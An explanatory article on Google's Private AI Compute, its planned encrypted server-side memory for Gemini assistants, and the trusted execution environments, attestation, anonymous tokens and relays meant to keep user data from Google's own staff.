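# Google's Private AI Compute and its secure server-side memory

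## What did Google announce in September 2026?

On 23 September 2026 Google announced a memory for Private AI Compute, its cloud system for running the Gemini family of large AI models on sensitive personal data. The memory is encrypted storage on Google's servers that lets an assistant carry context about a user between sessions and devices. The system's first version, launched in November 2025, kept nothing once a task ended. Google designed the system so that nobody except the user can read the user's data, not even Google's staff.

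Google announced plans for a persistent memory layer for Private AI Compute in a Google DeepMind blog post, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). In the summary, the "Google Private AI Compute Team", which is credited with the post, promises to bring "on-device privacy to cloud-scale memory". Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, quotes the team as saying the layer will "function like a secure digital vault in the cloud".

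Google's servers will store the user's context in encrypted form, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the context, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected part of the server. Software there decrypts the data in isolated memory, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts everything again.

The vault is a fair comparison only for how the memory is stored. A bank never needs to read what is in a safe-deposit box, but an assistant's memory is useless unless a model reads it, and the model runs on Google's computers. Encrypting a file so that only its owner can open it is old technology. It is much harder to let another company's computers work on the file without letting the company see it, and most of the vocabulary around Private AI Compute describes how Google tries to do this.

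### On the device or in the cloud

An AI model small enough to fit on a phone can process the user's messages or recordings without the data leaving the phone. A larger model has to run in a data centre, so the user's data must be sent there.

Processing on the phone used to be the default for the most sensitive data. Google's technical brief for the launch, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), lists audio from the user's surroundings, end-to-end encrypted messages and whatever is on the screen as examples. But Google also wants assistants that anticipate what a user needs, and Yagnik (2025), a Google vice president, argues in the launch post *Private AI Compute* that this sometimes takes more computing power than a device has.

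Moving AI processing from a phone to a server can weaken the privacy of messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it can't read it. But if the recipient asks for a summary of a long group chat and the phone is too weak to write one, the messages have to go to a company server in a form that the server can read. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) made this point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, five days before Google's announcement. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the device. For the features that don't, they observe that technology companies all offer the same remedy, a piece of protected hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). As their title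 indicates, they think the conflict remains despite it.

### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes three states of data. Data is "at rest" when it is in storage, "in transit" when it is crossing a network, and "in use" when a computer is processing it.

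Encryption protects a voice memo about a medical test on its way to a server, and can protect it again on the server's disk. But the server has to decrypt the memo before a model can use it, and the text then stays readable in the machine's memory until the work is done. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the same gap for business customers, whose prompts are in plaintext as soon as a model starts processing them.

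The operator of an ordinary cloud server can look at the data in its memory. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud company has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many. A dishonest employee could use that access, and so could an intruder who had taken over an administrator's account. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) adds in *Confidential computing* that this matters more than it once did because organisations have moved their processing out of their own data centres and lost direct control of it.

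The best-known way to compute on data without decrypting it is homomorphic encryption, in which a server performs arithmetic on encrypted values and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes an earlier essay of his that calls such techniques "expensive, esoteric". The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the computing speed of homomorphic encryption as low, against medium to high for protected hardware, and adds that homomorphic encryption alone doesn't assure the user that the server carried out the right computation. Google describes serving its models at millions of queries per second, and a slow method seems impractical at that volume, so Google, like the rest of the industry, turned to hardware.

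### Four terms: TEE, enclave, digest, attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's operator. ANSSI describes how it works in three steps. First, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program then works on the decrypted data, isolated from all other software. Finally, the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. An administrator who copied the contents of the memory chips during this process would get only encrypted data.

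The most relevant version here is AMD's SEV-SNP. It divides a server's memory into encrypted segments, each readable only by the virtual machine that uses it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server, normally has access to everything inside them, but it can't decrypt these segments. Meta uses TEEs for a job much like the group-chat summary above. It processes WhatsApp messages inside them with the aim of never seeing the text itself, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) by Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the system.

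The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that gives some assurance that outsiders can't view the data in it, alter the data, or alter the program. The last of these is important but easy to overlook. If Google's administrators could replace the program that summarises the memo with one that also copies it to a log file, encrypted memory wouldn't keep the memo private.

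An enclave is a running program, together with its data, inside such a protected environment. The summarising program and the memo it is reading form an enclave; the billing software on the same physical server sits outside it and can't see in. (Usage is loose. ANSSI, for one, applies the word to the protected environment itself.)

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the file changes at all, so does the digest. Google gives SHA-256 as an example of the kind it publishes. This standard method produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two people can therefore check whether they have exactly the same program by comparing 64 characters instead of the whole program.

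Remote attestation is a signed, hardware-backed statement of which software a distant server is running. The server's processor produces a report containing a digest of the running program and details such as the processor model and firmware version, then signs it with a key locked inside the chip. The client checks the signature by following a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer, then compares the digest with the expected one. For example, if a phone requires a digest beginning 2cf24dba and the one in the report begins 185f8db3, the phone ends the connection before sending anything private. If the digests match, the phone can set up its channel with an encryption key from the same report, which ensures that the channel ends inside the enclave it has just checked.

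The Confidential Computing Consortium doesn't promise absolute security. It aims to make spying by the machine's owner too expensive or impractical to be worth trying, and it doesn't cover the most sophisticated physical attacks. ANSSI says the technology adds real protection but isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. This is a problem for a system promoted on the basis that its own operator can't see the data.

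Attestation also has a limit that better chips would not remove. The phone can use a matching digest to confirm which program is running, but not whether that program behaves well. This hardly matters in the textbook case, where a customer such as a bank rents a server, writes its own program and checks that the server is running it. In Private AI Compute, however, Google both owns the machines and writes the programs. ANSSI is sceptical of arrangements of this general kind. It says users can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service" that a cloud company runs on its customers' behalf. Google's response is to let outsiders inspect the software and to publish the digests, which is why documents and audits made up so much of the September announcement.

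### The system before it had a memory

Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025, initially to extend Pixel phone features that had relied on the phone's own computing power. Yagnik named two: Magic Cue, which is meant to offer timely suggestions, and the Recorder app, which could now summarise transcripts in more languages. The Gemini models process users' data on TPUs, chips that Google designs for AI. AMD's TEE covers the ordinary processors that receive and route requests, but not the TPUs. Google built a hardened platform for the TPUs, a set of locked-down servers with security properties that Google itself describes as "comparable to a typical TEE".

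This first version was stateless, meaning it kept no user data after a request or session ended. A user could send a recording and get a summary back, but the servers then discarded both, so asking about the recording an hour later would mean sending it again. Pogorelec reports Google's view that the usual workaround, a list of facts and preferences about the user, doesn't give an assistant enough context for continuous help.

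Statelessness was also a defence. Google's 2025 brief listed "Ephemeral by design" first among its protections against rogue insiders, reasoning that an attacker who got in would find no past data. A persistent memory gives up that protection because it keeps user context on the server, in encrypted form, after a request ends. The keys on the user's devices must now protect data that the old system would have deleted, and must do so for as long as the memory exists. The old system had to protect a recording only while it was in use.

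### What Google published and what it only described

Along with the blog post, Pogorelec reports, Google released:

- an updated edition of its technical brief, which sets out the architecture;
- a public record of its server software, which Pogorelec describes as tamper-proof;
- the results of an independent audit;
- an invitation to the privacy community to examine the architecture, the protections, the security proofs and the protocols for verification.

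Google had taken most of these kinds of steps before. It issued a brief at the 2025 launch, and it was already publishing digests of its server programs in a public ledger before those programs handled any traffic. It had also hired the security company NCC Group, which audited the system between April and September 2025, as The Hacker News reported in *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025). In the 2025 brief, Google also said it would let experts inspect the attestation evidence exchanged between phone and server, continue the audits, make more of its code open to inspection and pay researchers who found flaws. The September 2026 release is best read as carrying out part of those plans and extending them to a system that now stores data.

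Pixel owners have used Private AI Compute without memory since 2025, but the memory layer is something Google "plans to add", in Pogorelec's words. Under the plan, the storage will be encrypted, the keys will stay on users' devices, and those devices will be able to check the server's software before they send anything personal. Google calls the memory a "new technical capability", which suggests that the engineering is well advanced, but Pogorelec names no product that uses it and gives no date for one. Google describes its scenarios, such as a user seeing assembly instructions through smart glasses and later pulling them up on a laptop, as examples of what the architecture could allow.

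## Why keep an assistant's memory on a server?

Many users of AI assistants could complain that the assistant forgets. Google's argument starts from this problem, which Google doesn't think a stored list of facts and preferences solves.

Suppose a user is assembling a wardrobe and asks for help at step 14, where a bracket won't fit. A list of facts saved from this exchange might include "is assembling a wardrobe" and "prefers short answers". Later, the user asks whether the bracket could go on upside down. The assistant needs the instruction sheet, the step number and the detail that the user has already tried turning the bracket round. The list could easily omit all three, because none looked like a lasting fact about the user. The person or model compiling the list has to decide what to keep before knowing the next question, and will often guess wrong.

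That is a good argument for a fuller memory, but the user's phone could hold the same material. The case for a server depends on people using more than one device. Google DeepMind promises to protect data "across devices", and both of Google's scenarios involve switching devices. In one, a user views assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opens them on a laptop. In the other, which Pogorelec also reports, a user resumes a conversation after moving between a mobile app and the web.

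These scenarios are modest. Ordinary chatbots have let users continue a chat from phone to browser for years, and an instruction sheet fits in a photograph or two. Doing this with data that Google can't read would be new. Simpler methods can achieve some or all of the same result, and the server-side memory is worth its risks only if it works better than they do.

### Keeping the memory on one device

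The surest way to stop a company from reading a memory is never to give it to the company. On 7 October 2026, two weeks after announcing the server-side memory, Google introduced Android on-device AI seal (AISeal), which protects a memory kept on the phone. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes AISeal as an enclave architecture for personalised AI.

The main worry with keeping an assistant's memory on a phone is malicious software, whereas on a server it is the company that owns the machine. A personal assistant may build up a knowledge graph, a database that links the user's emails, messages, calendar entries and activity in other apps. An intruder who took over the phone would find all of it in one place. Android confines each app to its own area, but the operating system enforces those boundaries, so an attacker who controls the operating system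 can get past them.

AISeal keeps the data in a protected virtual machine on the phone. A hypervisor called pKVM gives this machine its own memory, which Android and the rest of the phone's software can't reach. Google designed this to keep personal data isolated even if an attacker controls the whole operating system. Several services can share one protected machine, which saves memory and battery. They include encrypted databases that store and index the user's context, and assistants that use it. Google supplies a reference database, AppSearch, but phone manufacturers can substitute their own.

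Ang and Jiang use the example of an assistant summarising the user's schedule. The assistant queries the database inside the protected machine, and a model there writes the summary. Outbound controls should then let only the finished answer pass back to Android. Google plans much the same sequence for its servers and calls both systems a "vault".

AISeal can't do all of this yet, because running a model inside the protected machine depends on a future integration with AICore, the Android service that runs AI models on the phone. Even with that integration, the phone will be too weak to run the largest models, so answering a hard question will still require sending some of the memory to a server.

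The laptop in Google's scenario also can't use a memory stored on the phone if the user has lost the phone or its battery is flat. Software could copy the encrypted memory between devices, but every device would then need room for all of it, and a pair of glasses has little storage.

For someone who has one phone and asks mostly simple questions, on-device memory still looks like the better choice. There is no copy on a server to attack, and the user doesn't have to worry about which program a remote machine is running.

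### Storing the memory in an ordinary account

Google could instead store the memory as it stores most email, on its servers in a form that its own software can read. The Gemini app, Google's general-purpose chatbot, works this way. It keeps chats in the user's Google account, and since 2025 it has been able to draw on earlier chats when answering a new question. A user can already start a conversation on a phone and continue it in a browser. But in the app's 2025 privacy notice, Google told users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see.

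Apart from privacy, account storage is better in almost every way. Users can sign in on any device, and no memory is lost with a phone. The assistant could also work overnight while all the user's devices are switched off, though Google's new design seems to prevent this because only the devices hold the keys.

With an account, though, the user depends on Google's rules about who may look at the data and why. Those rules can be strict. For example, Google keeps images that wearers of its new smart glasses show to Gemini out of their Gemini History, AI training and ad targeting, as Pogorelec reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026). But a company can change its rules, an employee can break them, and a court can order the company to hand over any data it can read.

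How much this matters depends on the data. Many people accept the bargain for travel plans and recipes, as they have for email. Google built Private AI Compute for more sensitive data, the kind that, in Yagnik's words, "you might expect to be processed on-device". End-to-end encrypted messages are the clearest example. If an assistant saved a summary of a friend's encrypted messages in an ordinary account, it would undo much of the benefit of the encryption without the friend's consent.

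### Sending the context again each time

The strongest alternative to server-side memory is the system Google already runs, in which the phone sends any personal information a Gemini model needs along with the request. The phone would store the memory and send the relevant part with each question, and the server would delete everything after answering. The user would get the large model without leaving a lasting copy of the memory in the cloud.

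Whether this is practical depends mostly on size. The following figures are a rough illustration and don't come from Google. An English word with its space takes up about six bytes, so 100,000 words, the length of a longish novel, take up about 0.6 MB. A connection that uploads 10 megabits per second sends that in half a second. Thirty minutes of video at 2 megabits per second takes up 450 MB and needs six minutes to upload on the same connection. Sending the data with each of ten questions would mean uploading 6 MB for the text and 4.5 GB for the video, and the video uploads would take an hour.

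So resending works well for text and badly for long recordings. This weakens Google's case for server storage, because both of its scenarios involve little data. A conversation is mostly text, and a photograph of an instruction sheet might be 2 MB, which uploads in under two seconds. Storage on the server is really needed for an assistant that takes in hours of sound or video. Smart glasses may well lead to such assistants, but Google's examples don't include one.

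The phone could shrink even video by keeping one frame for every ten seconds. At 100 KB a frame, the half-hour of video would take up 18 MB. The phone could also search its own memory and send only the few pages or images that seem relevant. AISeal's database already indexes personal context, so it could presumably support such a search. But then a simple rule or a small model on the phone would decide what the large model receives, which is a milder form of the problem with fact lists. For example, the saved frames may miss the wardrobe's bracket if it was in view for only four seconds.

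A server-side memory doesn't remove this difficulty entirely. The model still has to read the context needed for each question, whether that comes from the phone or from storage in the same data centre, and if the memory is large, a program still has to choose which parts to read. But a server can search the full recording with far more computing power than a phone has, and can search it again when the next question is about something else.

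Resending also requires the device to have the context, and the laptop in Google's scenario has no record of the instruction sheet. An encrypted backup would solve that. Google's servers would store the backup without decrypting it, and the laptop would download it, decrypt it and send the relevant part to a stateless server. This would handle both of Google's scenarios with only the 2025 system and conventional storage. Google instead proposes to decrypt the memory inside the server's enclave, so the laptop or glasses don't have to download and search it all.

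The case for server-side memory is therefore strong mainly for someone with a large store of recordings, several devices (some of them weak) and data too private for an ordinary account. For a few years of text on a decent phone, local storage and a stateless cloud would do nearly as well. They would also avoid keeping a permanent copy on Google's servers, which is an advantage if the protection there ever fails.

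### Which products use it

The two launch features, Magic Cue on the Pixel 10 and the Recorder app, have little need for the new server-side memory. Recorder can summarize a recording from its transcript alone, and Magic Cue can get its context from the phone. Yagnik called these features "just the beginning".

As of 5 December 2026, no product was publicly known to use the new memory. Given the assembly scenario, the obvious candidate is Google's smart glasses, but on 13 November Pogorelec wrote that Private AI Compute "has not reached the glasses yet", so they lack even the version that keeps no memory between sessions. Meta is bringing its own protected cloud system to its glasses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*.

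Google developed its glasses with Samsung and the eyewear companies Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. They go on sale on 10 December 2026, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story. They have cameras and microphones but no display (Brown, 2026, *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*). "Viewing" instructions through this model would therefore have to mean looking at a printed sheet or another screen while the camera captures it.

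In the meantime, Google encrypts the data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or the cloud, writes Izadi (2026), who leads Google's work on such devices, in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. This encryption does not cover data in use on a server.

Keeping camera images out of Gemini History also means that a wearer who shows Gemini an instruction sheet in the morning probably won't find the picture there on a laptop in the evening. For Google's scenario to work, the image has to be stored somewhere. Google could put it in the user's account, where the company could read it, or in the planned encrypted memory, which is designed to prevent that.

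Many of the glasses' other safeguards are for people near the wearer. A light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers the light. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, software should redact bystanders' faces before the model processes the image. KSL reports that this redaction doesn't apply to photos and videos the wearer saves. Pogorelec treats the tamper detection and the redaction as design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material on display. Google also requires wearers to agree not to record people without permission, and may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms.

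Encrypting the memory would do little to protect these bystanders. It would keep Google from seeing pictures of them, but the person who took the pictures would hold the keys.

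## How does Private AI Compute handle a single request?

Suppose a Pixel owner records a conversation with a doctor about a medical test and asks the Recorder app for a summary. The phone has to send the transcript to a Gemini model in a Google data centre and receive a summary without letting anyone at Google read either one.

Google's technical brief of November 2025 describes the route a request takes, and NCC Group's audit report from the same month, *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*, adds many details. The phone obtains an anonymous token, connects through another company's relay and opens an encrypted session with a Google server called the frontend. The frontend passes the transcript to a group of servers called the inference pipeline, which picks a machine to run the model ("inference" means running a trained model). The servers send the summary back and delete the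 data. The memory layer that Google announced in September 2026 changes that last step, and may also change how the phone checks the frontend.

### A token that doesn't name the user

Google needs to know that requests come from real phones and that no single phone is sending millions of them. A token server checks the phone without receiving the transcript, and the servers that handle the transcript receive only a token with it. Google doesn't make users sign in because that would send their names to the servers along with their transcripts.

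The phone first proves that it is genuine, using a certificate its manufacturer built into a protected part of the hardware. The token server sends a signed, timestamped random number, and the phone signs a fresh chain of certificates that includes this number. An attacker couldn't reuse a recorded exchange, because the number would be wrong.

The phone then needs the server's signature on a token. If the server saw the token while signing it, Google could recognise it later, so they use a method called blind RSA. The phone disguises the token, the server signs the disguised version, and the phone removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original.

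As a small example, suppose the token is 5 and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The server's public number is 3 and its secret number is 7. The phone picks a random number, 2, to disguise the token and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The server signs the 7 by raising it to its secret power, and 7⁷ leaves 28. The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14, which is the server's signature on 5. Anyone can check the signature with the public number, since 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. The token server saw only 7 and 28, while whoever receives the token later sees 5 and 14. Other tokens with different disguises would also have produced 7, so the server can't work out the token from it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

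Before signing, the server checks the certificates. It also checks how many requests the phone has made, so that Google can limit heavy use. According to NCC Group, the phone has to contact this server again for every new prompt. As a result, Google shouldn't even be able to tell that two requests came from the same person.

### The relay

Every internet connection also reveals an IP address, which can point to a household or an office. The phone therefore connects through a relay that belongs to another company, Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay checks the token and opens a tunnel to Google, so the servers that process the transcript receive only the relay's address. The relay has the phone's address but can't decrypt the transcript.

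This step is meant to stop an attacker from targeting one person. For example, a Google employee who had broken into a server and wanted a particular politician's transcripts could use IP addresses to spot when the politician's phone connected. Without those addresses, the employee would have to search through everybody's requests and hope to recognise the right one.

Google describes singling out a user in this way as "computationally infeasible". That seems too strong, because the phrase normally refers to breaking a cipher, and this protection depends partly on two companies keeping to a contract. If Google and the relay company pooled their records, they could match requests to people. NCC Group thought the most likely way this could happen was through legal process, such as a court order. It also found that the timing of a phone's messages could sometimes identify its owner. A transcript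 may also contain the patient's name, which a relay cannot hide.

Still, unlike the later steps, the relay protects the user's identity even if Google as a company tries to discover it, as long as the relay company doesn't cooperate.

### Checking the first server

The phone opens an encrypted session with the frontend through the tunnel. The session uses Oak Session, an open-source variant of Noise (a public framework for encrypted channels) that adds attestation. The phone and the frontend each create a new pair of keys, exchange the public halves and derive a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. Because the keys are new for each session, someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's long-term key still can't decrypt the recording.

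This protects the messages from interception on a café's Wi-Fi, at the relay, or in the parts of Google's network in front of the frontend. An observer could still infer how long the transcript and summary were, because Google didn't pad the messages to a standard length. The timing of a request can also reveal information, for example if a phone asks for a summary whenever an email arrives. NCC Group considered the length leak generally useless to an attacker by itself, but recommended padding for especially sensitive uses.

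The encryption would be worthless if the phone had connected to an impostor. Google's brief describes ordinary remote attestation as the safeguard, but NCC Group's more detailed account shows that the phone itself did less. The phone's software contains a public key, and the phone accepts a server that can use the matching private key. Google's own systems decide which servers can use it:

1. The frontend's processor produces an attestation report on the software it is running.
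2. Borg Prime, the system that coordinates all the tasks on Google's network, checks the report and issues a signed authorisation that soon expires.
3. The frontend presents the authorisation to Keystore, a service that holds the private key.
4. Keystore uses the key on the frontend's behalf, and the session can go ahead.

The phone checks the frontend's key directly but relies on Google to check the software behind it. This lets Google update the frontend without sending every phone a new digest, but if Borg Prime authorised the wrong program, the phone would not detect it.

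The September 2026 design may improve on this by letting devices check the server's software before they send personal data. It will close a real gap if the phone examines the attestation evidence itself and doesn't just look for a key that Google controls.

The frontend also checks the state of the phone and whether the app is intact, which should keep out doctored phones and fake apps.

### From the frontend to the model

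The transcript is now in plain text in the frontend's memory. The frontend is a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, so a Google administrator who controls the physical server should see only encrypted memory. Researchers have found ways to attack SEV-SNP, most of them difficult. Google also keeps the frontend simple, which reduces the chance of a bug that leaks the transcript. The frontend converts the request into the format that the next servers need and passes it on. NCC Group read all of its code and found that it did no more than its job required.

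The request then goes to the inference pipeline, which also runs in AMD-protected virtual machines and chooses the TPU server that will run the model. The servers communicate over ALTS (Application Layer Transport Security), Google's protocol for encrypted connections between its own services. When a server starts, it creates a pair of keys. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation report and signs a statement that the public key belongs to a genuine enclave running a particular program. Two servers exchange and check these statements before any data passes between them, and they do not connect if either statement fails the check.

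The statements expire, so the servers have to agree on the time. An attacker who could turn back a server's clock might get it to accept an expired statement. Google guards against this with a time service whose messages are hard to forge.

The phone checks the frontend's key but doesn't check the pipeline or the TPU server itself. The frontend checks the pipeline, and the pipeline checks the TPU server. Google calls this "transitive trust". It suits a system that spreads work over a huge number of machines, because a phone can't know in advance which TPU server will be free.

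The system is only as secure as its weakest check, and the checks aren't independent because each relies on Borg Prime. NCC Group concluded that user data could escape only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allowed it, and that Google's procedures prevent any one insider from subverting these. Google as an organisation could still subvert them, for example by having Borg Prime authorise a modified frontend that sends a copy of every transcript elsewhere. The only protection left would be the relay, which would hide whose transcripts they were but not what they contained.

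NCC Group regards this power as unavoidable. The model has to run on a physical chip that handles the data in readable form, and whoever builds the chip could add a hidden way to extract that data. In theory, several companies could split the computation so that none of them sees the real data. But such methods so far work only for simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

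That argument is convincing for the chips but less so for Borg Prime. Secretly redesigning a TPU would take a long time and involve many people, while issuing a false authorisation would take only a software change. A phone that verified AMD's signature on the frontend's report, and compared the digest with a published one, wouldn't have to rely on Borg Prime for that first link. It would still have to trust Google's TPUs, but Google would find it much harder to cheat.

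### Why Google calls the TPU platform comparable to a TEE

Gemini runs on TPUs, but AMD built its protection for its own processors. As late as November 2026, Google told cloud customers in its documentation that they couldn't attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google therefore built its own protected platform around the TPU for Private AI Compute, starting with the sixth-generation chip, Trillium.

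Like a TEE, the platform is supposed to run only approved software, prove which software that is, and keep the machine's operator out. The proof starts with Titan, a Google-designed security chip. Titan anchors a series of checks that begins with the first changeable code to run when the server starts and continues up to the operating system. Google put keys tied to Titan into the machines at the factory. Only a server that passes the checks with these keys receives the secret key it needs to take part in Private AI Compute.

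Google removed shell access to keep the operator out. A shell is the command line through which an administrator can look at files, run programs and change settings. SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025) points out that many attackers also use one to install malicious software. Most large systems keep an emergency override, known as "break glass" access, but Google says Private AI Compute has none for user data.

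NCC Group found that the servers have two sets of access rules, a looser one for loading and repair and a strict one for when Private AI Compute is running. According to Google's documentation, switching a running server to the looser rules requires a fresh installation, so no user data should be left on it to read. NCC Group thought the rules looked appropriate but didn't examine how Google enforces them.

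Someone with physical access to the machine, such as a technician, could also try to plug in a device that copies its memory. To defend against this, Google uses memory encryption across the system and an IOMMU, a component that limits which areas of memory attached devices can reach. The buildings also have guards and locks.

It is reasonable to call the two platforms' protections "comparable", but they differ in two ways. SEV-SNP protects the data even from an administrator who gains access to the machine, whereas much of the TPU platform's protection comes from keeping administrators out. AMD also makes the processor that signs the frontend's report, so a company other than Google vouches for the machine. On the TPU platform, Google makes the security chip and the TPU, writes the software and runs the data centre.

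Outsiders also know much less about it. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says its author could find little public information on how Google extended confidential computing to its TPUs, even though the author had previously spent months reverse-engineering the equivalent feature in NVIDIA's chips.

### The answer comes back

When the model has written the summary, the TPU server returns it to the pipeline. The pipeline sends it to another group of servers, the AI safety modules, which check that it complies with Google's policies and doesn't include copyrighted material. These servers also have to read the summary, so Google runs them in enclaves as well. The summary then goes back to the phone. The network log in the phone's settings shows that a request went to Private AI Compute.

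In the 2025 system, the servers then discarded everything. NCC Group says they held user data only in working memory, not on disk, and for as short a time as possible.

With the 2026 memory layer, the enclave will instead save new context, encrypted, in a database labeled "per-user" in Google's diagram, as reproduced by Pogorelec. This fits awkwardly with the anonymous tokens of the 2025 design, which was meant to make two requests from the same person look unrelated. To remember Monday's conversation on Tuesday, an assistant has to open the same database, so something in the system has to find it. Google could still hide whose database it is, but it will be harder to hide that the same one is being used again.

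### Keeping data out of logs and crash reports

Much private data leaks without an attacker. If an odd character in the transcript crashes the summarising program, an ordinary server might save a copy of the program's memory, known as a core dump, to help engineers find the fault. The dump would contain the transcript, so engineers could read it while debugging.

Google's general rule is "no egress", meaning that data stays inside the system unless a policy specifically allows it to leave. The policies classify each item of data by sensitivity and cover the common ways data could leave, including through monitoring tools, logs and core dumps.

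NCC Group tested parts of this. Google had turned off core dumps for the three programs that it says are the only ones to process raw user data. Google's staff crashed each program while sharing their screen, and no dump appeared. But the tool for investigating crashes still displayed the programs' error messages, which can include the data that caused the error.

Google replied that it automatically removes user data quoted in log messages. Its software tags any work that involves user data, and the tag follows the request from server to server. When a tagged program writes to a log, the system deletes everything except the text that a programmer wrote in advance. A message such as "Could not read line: biopsy on 4 March" would become "Could not read line:". Google conceded that this filter might have bugs, though it runs automated tests to catch them.

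NCC Group also reviewed the lists of other Google services that the three programs may contact, which have more than 370 entries. It found few that obviously affected privacy, but the review was quick and the reviewers didn't know most of the services. The lists mainly guard against mistakes. Google's team acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore them, so Google has to keep such a program from running, which it does by requiring signed, authorised code and recording the digests of its programs in a ledger.

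### What Google can still count

Google collects some statistics from the system, such as how often summaries fail, using a method called confidential federated analytics. Open-source software inside a TEE processes the individual records, and Google sees only anonymous totals. One way to make a total anonymous is to add a little random noise, a technique called differential privacy.

Noise is necessary because even a total can expose someone. If Google knew that 1,000 summaries had failed among all users but one, it could infer from an exact total of 1,001 that the remaining user's summary had failed too. With noise, the published total might be 999 or 1,002 whether or not that user's summary had failed.

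The formal definition sets a limit on how much one person can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's data, and let M be the noisy calculation. Then for every possible result x:

Pr[M(D) = x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = x]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and a simple count needs noise of about 10 on average. If ε is 1, the factor rises to 2.7 and the average noise falls to about 1. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Google's 2025 brief mentions differential privacy but doesn't give a value for ε, so readers can't tell much about how strong the protection is, though the analytics software is open to inspection.

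### What the TPU 8tx adds

On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU system with confidential computing built into the hardware. It is one of two additions to the eighth generation of the chips (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It combines an existing TPU with AMD processors that support the same family of protections as Private AI Compute's frontend.

The AMD processor extends its protected environment to the TPUs connected to it. TechRadar reports that the processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts and other data stay encrypted in the AMD processor's memory and on the way to the TPU. AMD describes the protection during TPU processing as "hardware isolation", which isn't necessarily encryption. Google says these measures cause almost no slowdown.

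The 8tx would therefore at least partly address both differences between the hardened platform and an ordinary TEE. Google would rely more on encryption to keep administrators out, and a second company's hardware would check the TPU before any data reached it. But the TPU would still be Google's, so NCC Group's point about whoever builds the chip would still apply. TechRadar also notes that key security details remain unpublished.

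Google and AMD call the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. "Cloud" here refers to machines that customers can rent, while the hardened platform Google described in 2025 serves its own products, so the claim doesn't quite contradict what Google said then. It still suggests that Google saw room for improvement.

There is no good reason to assume that Private AI Compute runs on the 8tx or soon will. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the 8tx as "Coming soon" and describes it as built for "regulated enterprises and governments". Google has begun to let some customers install TPUs in their own data centres, and plans to offer the 8tx to selected customers in this way. Unlike Private AI Compute, a company that puts its model on a machine in someone else's building can't rely on Google's guards or on Google's ban on shell access, so it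 needs the hardware itself to keep the building's operator out.

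## How is the memory stored, unlocked and updated?

Under the 2025 design, Google's servers delete the transcript of the conversation with the doctor as soon as they send back the summary. With the planned memory, the user could record the conversation on a phone on Monday and ask on a laptop on Tuesday, "When did she say to stop the tablets?" Google's servers would store the transcript overnight in a form that Google can't read, but a model on those servers would have to read it on Tuesday to answer the question.

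Pogorelec outlines how this should work. For the question about the tablets, the cycle would be roughly:

1. Google stores the user's memory overnight in an encrypted database that holds nobody else's data.
2. On Tuesday the laptop checks that a Google enclave is running genuine, unaltered software, and opens an encrypted channel to it.
3. The laptop gives the enclave what it needs to unlock the database.
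4. The enclave decrypts the memory in isolated working memory and finds Monday's transcript.
5. A Gemini model reads the transcript and answers the question.
6. The enclave saves any new context from Tuesday, encrypts the memory again and puts it back in storage.

Pogorelec doesn't describe the handover in step 3, but there has to be one, because the enclave can't decrypt anything without a key and only the user's devices hold the keys.

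The model in step 5 may run outside the enclave. In the 2025 system, Gemini runs on TPUs, which AMD's memory encryption doesn't cover. If Google keeps that arrangement, the enclave has to send the transcript to the hardened TPU platform, so the decrypted text will exist on at least two machines.

### What goes into the database

A Thai-language article from the technology site QUASA (2026) points out that a lasting memory needn't contain everything. The system could save a message but not the model's answer, or save both and discard the intermediate work. QUASA expects what gets saved to depend on the products Google builds on the memory layer.

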